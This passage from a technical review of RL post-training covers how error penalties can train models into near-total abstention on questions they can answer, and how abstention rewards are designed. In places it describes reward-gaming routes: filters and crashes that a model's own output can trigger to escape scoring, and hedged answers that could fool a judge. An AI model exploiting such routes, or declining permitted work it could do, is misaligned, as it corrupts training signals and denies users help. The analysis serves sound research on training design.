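Even when the length limit is tight, masking can discard too much data. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes turning on a widely recommended setting that masks cut-off answers and seeing learning stall. Most of the answers were legitimately long, so the setting removed most of the batch and left too few answers in each group for their rewards to differ. Verma's remedy was to raise the length limit.

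Results for coding agents are also mixed. Liu and colleagues cite one project whose training collapsed when it masked cut-off attempts and recovered when it forced agents to submit, and another that trained successfully with masking and recovery hints. They warn against treating their own strict rule as universal.

An unfinished proof may be good work, but a tool call that the software cannot read is useless to the user, so penalising it adds little noise. The exception is a valid call that the software itself damaged.

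### Where samples vanish

Wherever training software discards data, an audit should check whether the model's own output can trigger the discard. Runs lost to random power cuts are safe to discard, but any discard the model can cause is a possible way to escape scoring. Verma advises knowing what fraction of the batch each setting drops. Splitting that fraction by task difficulty also helps, because dropping 3% overall could mean dropping 10% of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones.

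- Parsers that reject a call. The agent software OpenClaw regenerates a response after a malformed tool call. Song, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGym II*, remove the abandoned versions from their training data, so the model pays nothing for them. They also found that a parser reading the output as it arrives can occasionally cut off a valid call. Penalising the model for that would be wrong, and they fixed the parser instead.
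- Parsers that repair a call. Liu and colleagues fed malformed turns to four public training frameworks, and each still executed a call for most of them. When a call contained the same parameter twice, several parsers kept the last value and ran a command to delete a folder instead of one to list files.
- Crashes and timeouts. Song and colleagues exclude runs with explicit sandbox failures from both the baseline and the update, on the grounds that such failures have nothing to do with the model. This is usually true, but a model can also crash a sandbox by running a command that uses up its memory. The logs should show whether crashes follow particular commands.
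- Limits on length and turns. These need a check on how many of the cut-off outputs would have succeeded with more room, which a rerun of a small sample under a higher limit can estimate.
- Filters for loops. Song and colleagues discard a run if its record splits into too many branches, because this usually means repeated or failed generation. Since the model's own behaviour can cause that, the filter creates an exit.
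- Limits on age. Systems that generate and train at the same time drop runs that started too many model versions ago. Liu and colleagues were losing 27 runs per update this way, because slow runs held up their whole groups, until better scheduling cut the loss to 0.8. Slow runs are probably harder than average, so this filter may thin out the hard tasks.
- Missing rewards. Verma warns that a reward function which returns nothing can end up as a silent 0. Under a reward made only of penalties, 0 is the best score available.
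- Users who leave. If a pipeline keeps only sessions with a clear reaction, a response that makes the user give up and close the window costs the model nothing. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect longer background tasks to which users might return only every few hours. That leaves more time for a user to drift away without reacting, and a designer has to decide what reward, if any, the silence should earn.

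## Predicting what training will do with the incentive

A payoff table shows which choice earns more on each request, but training doesn't apply that choice directly. It makes many small changes to the weights, each based on the outputs the model happened to produce. A change that suits one request also shifts the model's behaviour on others, so the model can end up abstaining on requests where an attempt would clearly earn more.

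Two papers from the second half of 2026 try to predict when penalising bad output will teach a model to stop producing any. Che and colleagues describe how training can make a model stop answering almost completely, even on questions it gets right. Bottman and Oblomkov offer a test based on the model's success rate before training, and find that a model can keep producing output under a penalty slightly harsher than the test allows if its attempts improve quickly enough.

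### A gate that closes

Che and colleagues treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a gate. On a given question the model answers with probability p, and v is the log-odds of answering, log(p/(1 − p)). If an answer is right with probability q, an attempt earns m = q − (1 − q)λ on average, while abstaining earns 0. The average reward on the question is pm, and a policy gradient update moves v in proportion to

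p(1 − p)m.

The sign of m matches the payoff table, so the push is always in the right direction for that question. The size of the push depends on p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as abstention becomes certain. With λ = 4.5 and a 95% chance of success, m is 0.725. The push towards answering is then 0.18 when the model answers half the time, 0.007 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.00007 when it answers once in ten thousand tries. Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no correction.

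Many training setups include a KL anchor, a term that penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) One would expect the anchor to pull a silent model back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that its pull on v is

βp(1 − p)(v₀ − v),

where β is the anchor's strength and v₀ is the starting log-odds. The distance from v₀ grows as the gate closes, but p(1 − p) shrinks much faster. For a model that started by answering 88% of the time, the pull is 0.5β when the answer rate has dropped to 50% and about 0.001β when it has dropped to 0.01%. The reward's push and the anchor's pull fade together because they share the same factor.

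The anchor fails here because, in its usual form, it compares the two models on outputs drawn from the current policy, and a policy that has stopped answering produces almost no answers to compare. The total penalty for never answering is therefore finite. For the model that started at 88%, it is log(1/0.12), or about 2.1, before multiplication by β. In one setting that Che and colleagues calibrated to public test results, β would have to exceed 0.116 for the anchor to make total abstention score worse than the starting policy. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as typical values.

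If the comparison averaged over the starting model's outputs instead of the trained model's, the penalty would grow without limit as answers disappear. This would hold the answer rate at roughly the order of β, but standard training does not use this version. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied, has the same weakness as the standard penalty.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

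A vanishing push keeps a closed gate closed, but it doesn't explain why the gate would close on a question the model can answer, since m is positive there. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own independent gate, training would settle close to the best choice in the payoff table. Collapse, a drift towards abstaining on everything, needs three conditions together.

- Answering everything loses points on average, which means that the average chance of success is below λ/(1 + λ).
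- Questions share a bounded readout. The gate on every question depends on a single confidence signal with fixed upper and lower limits, plus a bias common to all questions.
- Abstention is a discrete action, which the model either takes or does not take during training.

Suppose 80% of the training questions have a 25% chance of success and 20% have a 95% chance, with λ at 4.5. An attempt at a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and an attempt at an easy one gains 0.725. While the model answers both kinds about equally often, the common bias follows the average over all questions, which is −2.36, so the bias falls and the gates close on easy questions as well as hard ones. By the time the model has stopped losing points on hard questions, p(1 − p) is tiny everywhere, and the gradient from the easy questions is too weak to reopen their gates soon.

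Removing any one condition prevents the collapse in the models Che and colleagues analyse. In their simulations, half the questions had a 90% chance of success and half had 20%. With a penalty of 4.5 and a fairly reliable confidence signal, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of questions, but the trained policy answered none. With a penalty of 1, answering everything gained points on average, and training reached the best policy. Removing the limits on the confidence signal also let the policy recover. Their proposed remedy removes the third condition by making the model always answer and state its confidence.

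In this theory, a collapsed policy can eventually recover. While the gates are nearly shut, the policy slowly becomes more sensitive to the confidence signal, so the few answers it still gives come increasingly from easy questions. Eventually the average push on the bias turns positive. This can take very long, because the time needed grows exponentially with the sensitivity required. In one simulation, the rate of sampled answers began to recover after about 11,500 units of training time. A deployed version that always takes the more probable action would have kept abstaining until between 30,000 and 50,000 units.

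The reward curve gives little warning of this. In the example with easy and hard questions, a model that answers everything earns −2.36 per question, and a model that answers nothing earns 0. The best possible policy, which answers only the easy questions, earns 0.145. A complete collapse therefore achieves about 94% of the possible improvement in reward. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the shortfall below zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The average reward would rise steeply and then gradually flatten, as it also does in successful training.

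### What GRPO does to the penalty

The calculation so far assumes that training uses the rewards as the designer set them. But standard GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which can erase the penalty.

Suppose a model makes G tries at one question, answering once and abstaining G − 1 times. If the answer earns R and each abstention earns 0, the group's average is R/G and its standard deviation is |R|√(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is then √(G − 1) if R is positive and −√(G − 1) if R is negative. Because the size of R cancels, in a group of eight a right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

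Once answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one, every penalty therefore acts as a penalty of 1, and the answering threshold moves to 50%. With λ = 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so on a question with a 70% chance of success, training lowers the answer rate while answers are common and raises it once they are rare. If each question had its own gate, the rate would settle on the order of 1/G, and the group size would determine how often the model answered such questions. Che and colleagues point out that this produces some of the wrong answers the penalty was meant to prevent.

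The lower effective penalty doesn't necessarily stop a model from collapsing. In the mix of 80% hard and 20% easy questions, a penalty of 1 gives an attempt an average value of −0.5 on hard questions and 0.9 on easy ones. The overall average is −0.22, so the common bias still falls.

When the model abstains on every try in a group, the rewards don't differ, so the group contributes nothing to the update. If the model answers one time in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight are like this. DAPO, the training recipe that also masks cut-off answers, discards these groups and samples replacements until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this does not change the expected push from the reward per sample generated. Each update is larger but needs more samples, and its direction stays the same.

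Adjusting the abstention reward inside GRPO has side effects for a related reason. *TIAR* (2026) tried raising that reward on hard questions and lowering it on easy ones. This changed the average and standard deviation of each group's rewards, which also distorted the advantages of right and wrong answers. Accuracy was 0.76% lower than with a fixed abstention reward.

### Tests on language models

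Che and colleagues tested the collapse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, using short factual questions. In their training mix, 80% of the questions had a success rate of 15–35% and 20% had a rate of at least 90%. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could read the exact probability that it would answer each question. They used a leave-one-out baseline, which scores each try against the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalisation could not have caused any collapse.

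In all three runs, which differed only in their random seed, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates, measured on 500 held-out questions that the model could answer. By the 8,000th update it was at most 0.00002.

A model might stop answering because training has damaged its knowledge. To test this, Che and colleagues also ran forced attempts, in which the model could not abstain, and found that it still had the knowledge it had stopped using. With 256 forced attempts per question, 94–97% of answers were right throughout training. For at least 432 of the 500 questions in each run, they could show with 95% confidence that the chance of success stayed above the 82% threshold at every check.

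Three control runs tested whether the hard questions were responsible. They removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the anchor, the training data and the random choices the same. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient on a fixed set of questions was 0 and the anchor's was below 0.000000001. In the control, the reward's gradient was 108. These results are strong evidence for the shared bias, since a general effect of the penalty or of the refusal symbol would have stopped the control runs from answering too.

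A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did partly recover. It started out more cautious, answering 51% of the questions it could answer when allowed to abstain. Its median probability of answering still collapsed by the tenth update and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates. The median returned to 1.0 between updates 6,310 and 7,943, but the average reached only 0.65, so the model remained unlikely to answer many questions. This was a single run, but the theory predicts a late and partial escape. A training run of a few hundred updates would have ended long before this recovery.

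The training mix in these experiments was built to meet the first condition, so they don't show whether ordinary data would. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, using rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They report that abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell, often until the model abstained on everything, which they call the "abstention trap". Early in training, the most common kind of group that could teach the model about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions always have a positive advantage in such a group.

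Answering lost points on average in this experiment without any special construction, because before training the Llama model was right on about 41% of the questions it attempted and the Qwen model on about 34%, both below the 50% threshold. But the outcome varied. In the final comparison on Natural Questions, the Llama model trained with this reward still answered 46% of questions and the Qwen model 17%. Che and colleagues note that TruthRL, which uses the same three rewards, avoided runaway refusal, and suggest that answering may have earned points on average with its data.

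Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found similar collapses outside factual questions. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount in between for a safe fallback. In one test, a small network could always reach the goal of a maze but had an easier safe square nearby. With a fallback reward of 0.4, the network went to the safe square every time within a few updates, under both GRPO and the leave-one-out baseline. With the leave-one-out baseline, a fallback reward of 0.1 nearly eliminated use of the fallback, while every reward they tried from 0.3 upwards caused a collapse. Entropy bonuses did not help, as the theory would suggest.

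The same team trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Minesweeper, with a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing the board. Trained with the leave-one-out baseline, the model never hit a mine and never finished a board. With the same rewards but a training objective designed to keep the gradient from vanishing, it finished 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%. The model could therefore learn a good policy under these rewards, but the usual updates failed to reach it.

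### Attempts that improve before they die out

Bottman and Oblomkov begin with a simpler comparison, between a safe option that earns b for certain and an attempt that earns r with probability p. The attempt earns more on average when pr/b is above 1. For an error penalty, this ratio is the model's average success rate divided by the answering threshold, so the first of the three conditions for collapse is met exactly when the ratio is below 1.

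Most of the experiments use a false claim as the safe option. In one task, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. Answering "correct" earns a reward of b without a check, while answering "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. When the function is buggy, the model can still answer "correct" and collect a guaranteed reward without looking for such an input, as it could by abstaining in other settings. Another task uses Datalog, a simple logic language, and asks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules.

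Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as making the harder, honest claim on at most 20% of the tasks that call for it. Some runs that started below 1 also avoided collapse. The ratio uses the success rate before training, and that rate can rise. When the ratio is below 1, Bottman and Oblomkov describe training as a race, because each update makes attempts rarer but the remaining attempts also get better. If the success rate rises far enough while attempts are still fairly common, the ratio passes 1 and attempts become more common again.

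One experiment tested this idea by comparing the normal reward, which checks the model's output, with a lottery. The lottery rewarded attempts at random, at the starting model's success rate, so its average reward was the same at first but it gave the model no reason to improve. In nine matched pairs of runs that started at a ratio below 1, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the normal-reward runs survived, two collapsed and two finished in between. On the easier Datalog task, all four normal-reward runs at a ratio of 0.95 fell and then recovered to 68–85%, as the success rate rose from 77% to about 86%.

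Their experiment on school maths is the closest to ordinary abstention. Qwen2.5-1.5B could give a number or write "I don't know", and the break-even penalty was 2.34. The trained model still answered 97–99% of held-out problems at a quarter of that penalty, and 97% at 0.8 times that penalty.

At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, where the simple test predicts collapse, the model still answered 94% of problems. At that penalty, answering scores better than abstaining only when accuracy is above 75%, and the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed that level within 40 updates. Most of this gain was real improvement rather than the effect of skipping hard problems, since accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run that hardly abstained. The model also abstained more often on harder problems, declining 11% of those it had solved in at most five of eight tries before training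 and 1% of the rest.

At four times the break-even penalty, the accuracy threshold for answering was 90%. Accuracy reached only 77–80% before both runs all but stopped producing answers, between updates 40 and 80. Both runs ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of problems, including every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight tries. According to a reward table, answering those problems would have been the better choice.

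The ratio makes these runs comparable with the factual-question experiments. The school maths rows below come from Bottman and Oblomkov, the Natural Questions rows from Gao and colleagues, and the last row from Che and colleagues.

| Questions and error penalty | Success rate before training | Answering threshold | Ratio | Answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 0.59 | 70% | 37% | 1.90 | 97–99% |
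| School maths, 1.88 | 70% | 65% | 1.07 | 97% |
| School maths, 2.93 | 70% | 75% | 0.94 | 94% |
| Natural Questions, 1 (Llama) | 41% | 50% | 0.82 | 46% |
| School maths, 9.38 | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 1% or less |
| Natural Questions, 1 (Qwen) | 34% | 50% | 0.68 | 17% |
| Built mix, 4.5 (1.5B model) | about 46% | 82% | 0.56 | Median under 0.01% on answerable questions |

The ratio predicts fairly well which runs keep answering, but less well how much the others abstain. The runs differ in length, training method and subject, so the order of the last four rows means little.

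### Early dips and a ceiling on generous pay

In the Python task, the safe answer, "correct", was also the right one for half of the training functions, and training on those functions made the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy ones too. Bottman and Oblomkov measure this spillover as κ (kappa), and derive that honest attempts increase at a given update only if the ratio exceeds 1 + κ. For this condition, they calculate the ratio from the current success rate, giving more weight to tasks on which the model's answer still varies between the two claims.

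On code, the ratio needed at the start was about 2.1. In a run that begins with a ratio between 1 and that level, the flagging rate should fall at first, then recover as the model settles the cases where the safe option is right and κ shrinks. One code model initially flagged 66% of buggy functions. Trained at a ratio of 1.25, it flagged none by the 30th update and 39% by the 100th. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) may describe the same pattern with abstention. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, it reports excessive abstention that was temporary under one penalty and became universal under a harsher one.

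Removing the correct functions from training got rid of the dip. The model flagged 92% of buggy functions by the tenth update, but by the 30th it was also calling every correct function buggy. The spillover had also kept the model choosing the safe option when that was the right answer.

Rewarding attempts too heavily causes a milder form of the same problem. From gradients measured before training, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that above a ratio of about 2.2, the push towards "buggy" would begin to make models mislabel more correct functions. At a ratio of 2, two code models recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions after training, close to their starting levels of 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%. The prediction held for both models, though each was trained only once at each setting.

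For a coding agent, clear requests would correspond to the buggy functions and ambiguous requests to the correct ones. Training on ambiguous requests could then make the agent ask more questions for a while, even about clear requests, and a very large reward for edits could make it edit when it should ask. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to measure the agent's behaviour on each kind of request separately.

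### Generous, then cut

If a model's success rate can rise during training, a designer who wants a harsh reward does not have to start with it. Bottman and Oblomkov propose a schedule they call "generous, then cut":

1. Train with real checking at a ratio above 1, so that attempts stay common and improve.
2. Measure the trained model's success rate, and switch to the harsher reward once the ratio calculated from that rate is above 1.

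On the harder Datalog task, the starting model succeeded on 66% of its attempts, which gave the target reward a ratio of 0.92. In three runs trained at that reward from the start, the rate of honest claims fell to 4–15% and finished at 20–47%. An initial phase that rewarded only valid proofs raised the success rate to 77%, which gave the same target reward a ratio of 1.07. In three runs continued from there, the rate of honest claims never fell below 67% and finished at 78–82%.

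On the easier task, 100 generous updates followed by a cut to 0.95 kept honest claims at 89–99%. When the generous phase used the lottery instead, the success rate did not improve, and honest claims fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. Real checking in the first phase therefore prevented a deep dip, but it was not necessary for recovery.

Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on abstention, which would mean starting with a small error penalty and increasing it later. On their school maths problems, raising accuracy from 70% to 79% would increase the break-even penalty from 2.34 to about 3.8, still well below a penalty of 9.

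Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the same approach would help some models more than others. When they gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 56% for the Llama model and 37% for the Qwen model. If a penalty of 1 for wrong answers were then introduced, the accuracy threshold would be 50%, so only the Llama model would pass the test.

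### Where the predictions agree and how far they reach

The papers agree more than their conclusions suggest, because all three make the same comparison. Che and colleagues require that answering everything lose points on average, Bottman and Oblomkov predict trouble below a ratio of 1, and Arora and colleagues observe that training can produce a useful policy when the fallback reward is below the success rate. Each paper also finds that what a model learns on one task carries over to others or that a nearly silent model learns very little, and a payoff table doesn't show these effects.

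Che and colleagues disagree with Bottman and Oblomkov about whether a model can improve fast enough to avoid collapsing into abstention. The main theory of Che and colleagues assumes a fixed chance of a right answer. When they let that chance change in a simulation, the model still collapsed. Average success had to rise by 0.27 for answering to yield more reward than abstaining, but it had risen by only about 0.005 before the collapse. That simulation started at a ratio of 0.67, whereas Bottman and Oblomkov, using the easier Datalog task, find that improvement can outpace collapse at ratios of about 0.92–0.95. Both results can be right, because a model close to the threshold needs only a small improvement, while a model far below it stops attempting answers before it improves enough.

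The length of the runs explains another difference. Bottman and Oblomkov describe their collapses as apparently permanent, but their runs lasted at most 200 updates. The 7-billion-parameter model that recovered took more than 6,000 updates to do so. Update counts are also hard to compare across setups because they depend on the learning rate and batch size.

Less is known about standard GRPO. Che and colleagues tested its effect on the penalty by training a four-parameter gate on a fixed signal from a language model, and their measurements matched the theory closely. Their full-model runs used a different baseline. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They calculate that including it would have lowered the critical ratio on the easier Datalog task from about 1 to 0.77, but they did not train a model to check.

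The language models in all these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. In the experiments that most clearly isolate the cause, a refusal was a single token at the start of the response. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free-form text, where a model can begin an answer and back out halfway. Bottman and Oblomkov's code task involved judging short functions, and Arora and colleagues did not study coding agents. An agent can also read files before deciding whether to edit, so it has more information about its chances of success than a model that must choose between answering and refusing in its first token.

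With those reservations, the theory adds another possible explanation for Composer's falling edit rate. In the invented mix of requests used earlier, an error penalty of 1 gives a ratio of 1.3, so the agent should keep editing. A penalty of 3 gives a ratio of 0.87. Editing the easy 40% of requests is still the better choice according to the payoff table, but if the agent's decisions share a common bias, training could push the edit rate well below that. Even a reward that favoured good edits might therefore have produced a decline that showed no sign of levelling off. To check this, Cursor would need to compare its average acceptance rate with the reward's threshold.

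## Setting the reward for declining to answer

When penalties teach a model to stop attempting tasks, a natural fix is to keep abstention available but change its reward. If the reward for "I don't know" is too low, the model will guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's code fix passes a project's tests. If two models know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser scores higher on all nine. A developer who cares about leaderboards therefore has a reason to release the guesser. Adding a few tests for made-up answers would not change this much, since so many other tests favour guessing.

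The paper proposes adding stated thresholds, with matching penalties, to these mainstream tests. If a model gets a question right in 80% of attempts, answering it earns an average of 0.2 points under a stated threshold of 75%. Under a threshold of 90%, answering loses an average of 1 point, so the model should decline. When a test doesn't state the penalty, harsh marking favours a cautious model and lenient marking favours a bold one. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do well under both by following the instruction.

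*TIAR* describes a method by Wu and colleagues that applies the same idea in training. The user specifies a risk level t, and the model earns 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Answering then has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being right is above t.

A stated penalty requires no information about what the model knows, but someone has to choose the number, and the model has to be able to act on it. Developers could also game it by training a model to be careful whenever it sees the test's standard wording and to bluff everywhere else.

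### One question under several rewards

A training reward can use more information than exam scoring can. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give abstention the same reward on every question. *TIAR* adjusts the reward to the model's current success on the question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, use the model's success before training, and add a correction when the model abstains more or less than expected. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, make the reward depend on whether the question has an answer.

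The table shows what each design pays on a question with an 80% success rate.

| Design | Average for an attempt | Abstaining | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong marking | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| Stated 75% threshold | 0.2 | 0 | 75% |
| Fixed reward, Wei and colleagues | 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| *TIAR* | 0.6 | −0.6 | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, cautious setting | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, bold setting | 0.8 | 0.04 | About 25% |
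| Liang and colleagues, solvable question | 0.8 | −1 | 0% |

All of them favour attempting this question. They differ in how strongly they favour it, and in what they do with harder ones.

### A fixed reward

Wei and colleagues train with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The group's average reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of tries. An abstention therefore has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. On the 80% question this rarely happens, so training teaches the model to abstain less often there.

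Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the three-way reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions, reduced wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% in tests with retrieved documents. A version that scored abstentions as −1, the same as errors, answered 60.3% of questions right but 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. On a difficult subset where almost no method found the answers, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5% of questions.

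The figures support Che and colleagues' explanation for why this model did not stop answering altogether. Before training, about 53% of its attempts in this setting were right, just above the 50% threshold.

Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward.

| Abstention reward | Answering threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
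| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 strikes the best balance, because it gives the highest value of right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure also values an abstention at 0, so it favours a reward of 0. If an abstention were worth half a right answer to the user, a reward of 0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 points to 49.2. The experiment gives stronger evidence that changing the reward in this range changes behaviour smoothly than that 0 is the best reward.

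Other models respond much less smoothly. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The ratio in the table, used earlier to predict collapse, is the success rate before training divided by the answering threshold.

| Model and abstention reward | Ratio | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
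|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, −0.25 | 1.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite 2B, 0 | 0.94 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite 2B, 0.3 | 0.72 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B, −0.25 | 1.80 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 4B, 0 | 1.35 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen 4B, 0.3 | 1.04 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Jha and colleagues write that rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 consistently reduce errors "without severe accuracy degradation" on multiple-choice tasks. That describes the Granite model poorly, since it went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing within that range. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points mean little, but these changes are far larger. The ratio fits these results too, since the Granite model declined most questions only in the runs where the ratio was below 1.

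On open-ended maths problems, the same team had the opposite problem. The Granite model almost never said "I don't know", so training had no abstentions to reward, and after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it still never abstained. The team then fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on examples in which "I don't know" replaced its wrong answers. After reinforcement learning with the same reward, it abstained on 81% of problems.

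The untrained model had solved about half of these problems, well above the 37.5% threshold that this reward sets, but the fine-tuning seems to have made it worse at maths. Even with an abstention reward of −0.95, which makes nearly any attempt worthwhile, only 27% of its attempts were right. A team that teaches abstention by example should therefore measure the success rate again before choosing the reward.

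A fixed reward for abstaining needs only a judge that can tell right answers, wrong answers and abstentions apart, but that judge is also the weak point. If it counts a hedge such as "possibly 1912, though I can't be sure" as right when the date is right and as an abstention when the date is wrong, a model could earn more reward by hedging.

### Following the model's success on each question

*TIAR* criticises fixed rewards for giving abstention the same value on an easy question as on a hopeless one. Let p be the share of attempts in a group that are correct, not counting abstentions. The paper proposes valuing abstention at the loss it avoids minus the gain it forgoes, (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. This is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

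An attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, which beats 1 − 2p whenever p is above one half. The answering threshold is therefore 50%, the same as with a fixed reward of 0. What changes is the size of the incentive, which doubles on every question. (The formula charges the forgone gain to abstention, although the comparison with attempts already includes it.)

Putting this value directly into the reward distorts GRPO's averages, as the small loss of accuracy in the earlier trial showed. *TIAR* therefore leaves the rewards at 1, 0 and −1, lets GRPO compute its advantages, and only then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention. If eight tries at the 80% question produce four right answers, one wrong answer and three abstentions, standard GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of −0.54, and the adjustment lowers it to −1.14. The advantages of the five answers don't change.

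The method needs no information beyond the group itself, so it adds little overhead. But when all eight tries are abstentions, p can't be computed and the algorithm skips the adjustment. The method can therefore discourage needless abstention while the model still attempts a question on some tries, but not once it abstains on all of them. It also treats failure as evidence of difficulty, so if the model starts answering a question carelessly, p falls and abstaining on that question becomes more advantageous.

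The evidence for an improvement is weak. With a Llama model, the adjusted version scored higher than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets. The score combines how many unanswerable questions the model declined with how many of its abstentions were warranted. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 steps on 656 questions.

The claim of the best scores in five of six categories holds only if one pools the results of two models and counts ties. On one test set, accuracy was 54% with no adjustment, 37% at a strength of 0.3, 56% at 0.5 and 55% at full strength. The drop to 37% looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the adjustment, and it is much larger than the reported improvements.

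### Correcting the overall rate

Zhang and colleagues trained search agents, which look up several documents before they answer. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so any positive reward for abstaining made it score higher than a wrong answer. Abstaining was also much easier than a long search. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model without preparing it first, a fixed abstention reward of 0.05 made it decline 99.9% of questions. With no such reward, the same model learned to answer 49% of questions correctly.

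A reward of 0.05 should favour abstaining only on questions the agent has less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. GRPO's normalisation probably made the reward's effect larger. In a group of 16 with one abstention and 15 wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of about 3.9 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.9. Such groups are probably common early in training, when the agent searches badly, so even a small reward can teach it to abstain before it learns to search.

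Their own design has two parts. Before training, they measure the success rate p of a version that never abstains, for each question, and set a base reward for abstaining of 1 − p^γ. The exponent γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and lower values make abstaining less attractive. On the 80% question the base reward is 0.2 at γ = 1 and about 0.04 at γ = 0.2. (They treat any p below 5% as 5%, so that hopeless questions do not pay too well.)

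During training, a correction compares the share of abstentions in the batch with the share that the base rewards imply. As the actual share rises from the expected level towards 100%, the abstention reward falls towards −1. Suppose γ is 0.2, the expected share is 20% and the agent abstains on 60% of the batch. That is halfway from the expected share to 100%, so the reward for abstaining on the 80% question falls to −0.48. This guards directly against collapse, because the penalty is largest when the agent abstains on almost everything.

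The correction also raises the reward for abstaining when the agent abstains too rarely. If the agent abstains on only 2% of that batch, the reward for abstaining on the 80% question rises to 0.90, more than the 0.8 an attempt earns. The correction controls how often the agent abstains much more than which questions it declines. An agent could reach the target rate by declining questions that require tedious searches, though the base reward is still higher for declining the ones it tends to fail.

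With γ = 0.2, the unprepared model declined 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly, so the design prevented the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also tested a model first trained on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| Reward for abstaining (prepared model) | Right | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
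| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

The adjusted reward at γ = 0.2 scores higher than the fixed reward of 0.2 in both accuracy columns. This is a better result than most in this area, though it comes from one model tested on three sets of questions. Preparation also mattered a great deal, since the prepared model kept answering questions even when the fixed reward for declining was 0.8.

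The design needs an extra pass over the training questions to estimate each p, and the estimates then stay fixed while the agent improves. In a similar design, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question before training and gave the model a reward of 1 for abstaining if none was right. Adding this to their three-way reward lowered the difference between right and wrong answers on CRAG from 37.2 points to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the model's knowledge changing after the measurement.

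Zhang and colleagues also raise a fairness problem. Models tend to do worse on questions about minority cultures or in languages with little training text, so a reward based on past success may teach the agent to decline those questions most often.

### Paying for the right explanation

Liang and colleagues consider questions that nobody could answer from the information given, where a good response is to point this out. One of their examples is finding the value of x² + y when y is never defined.

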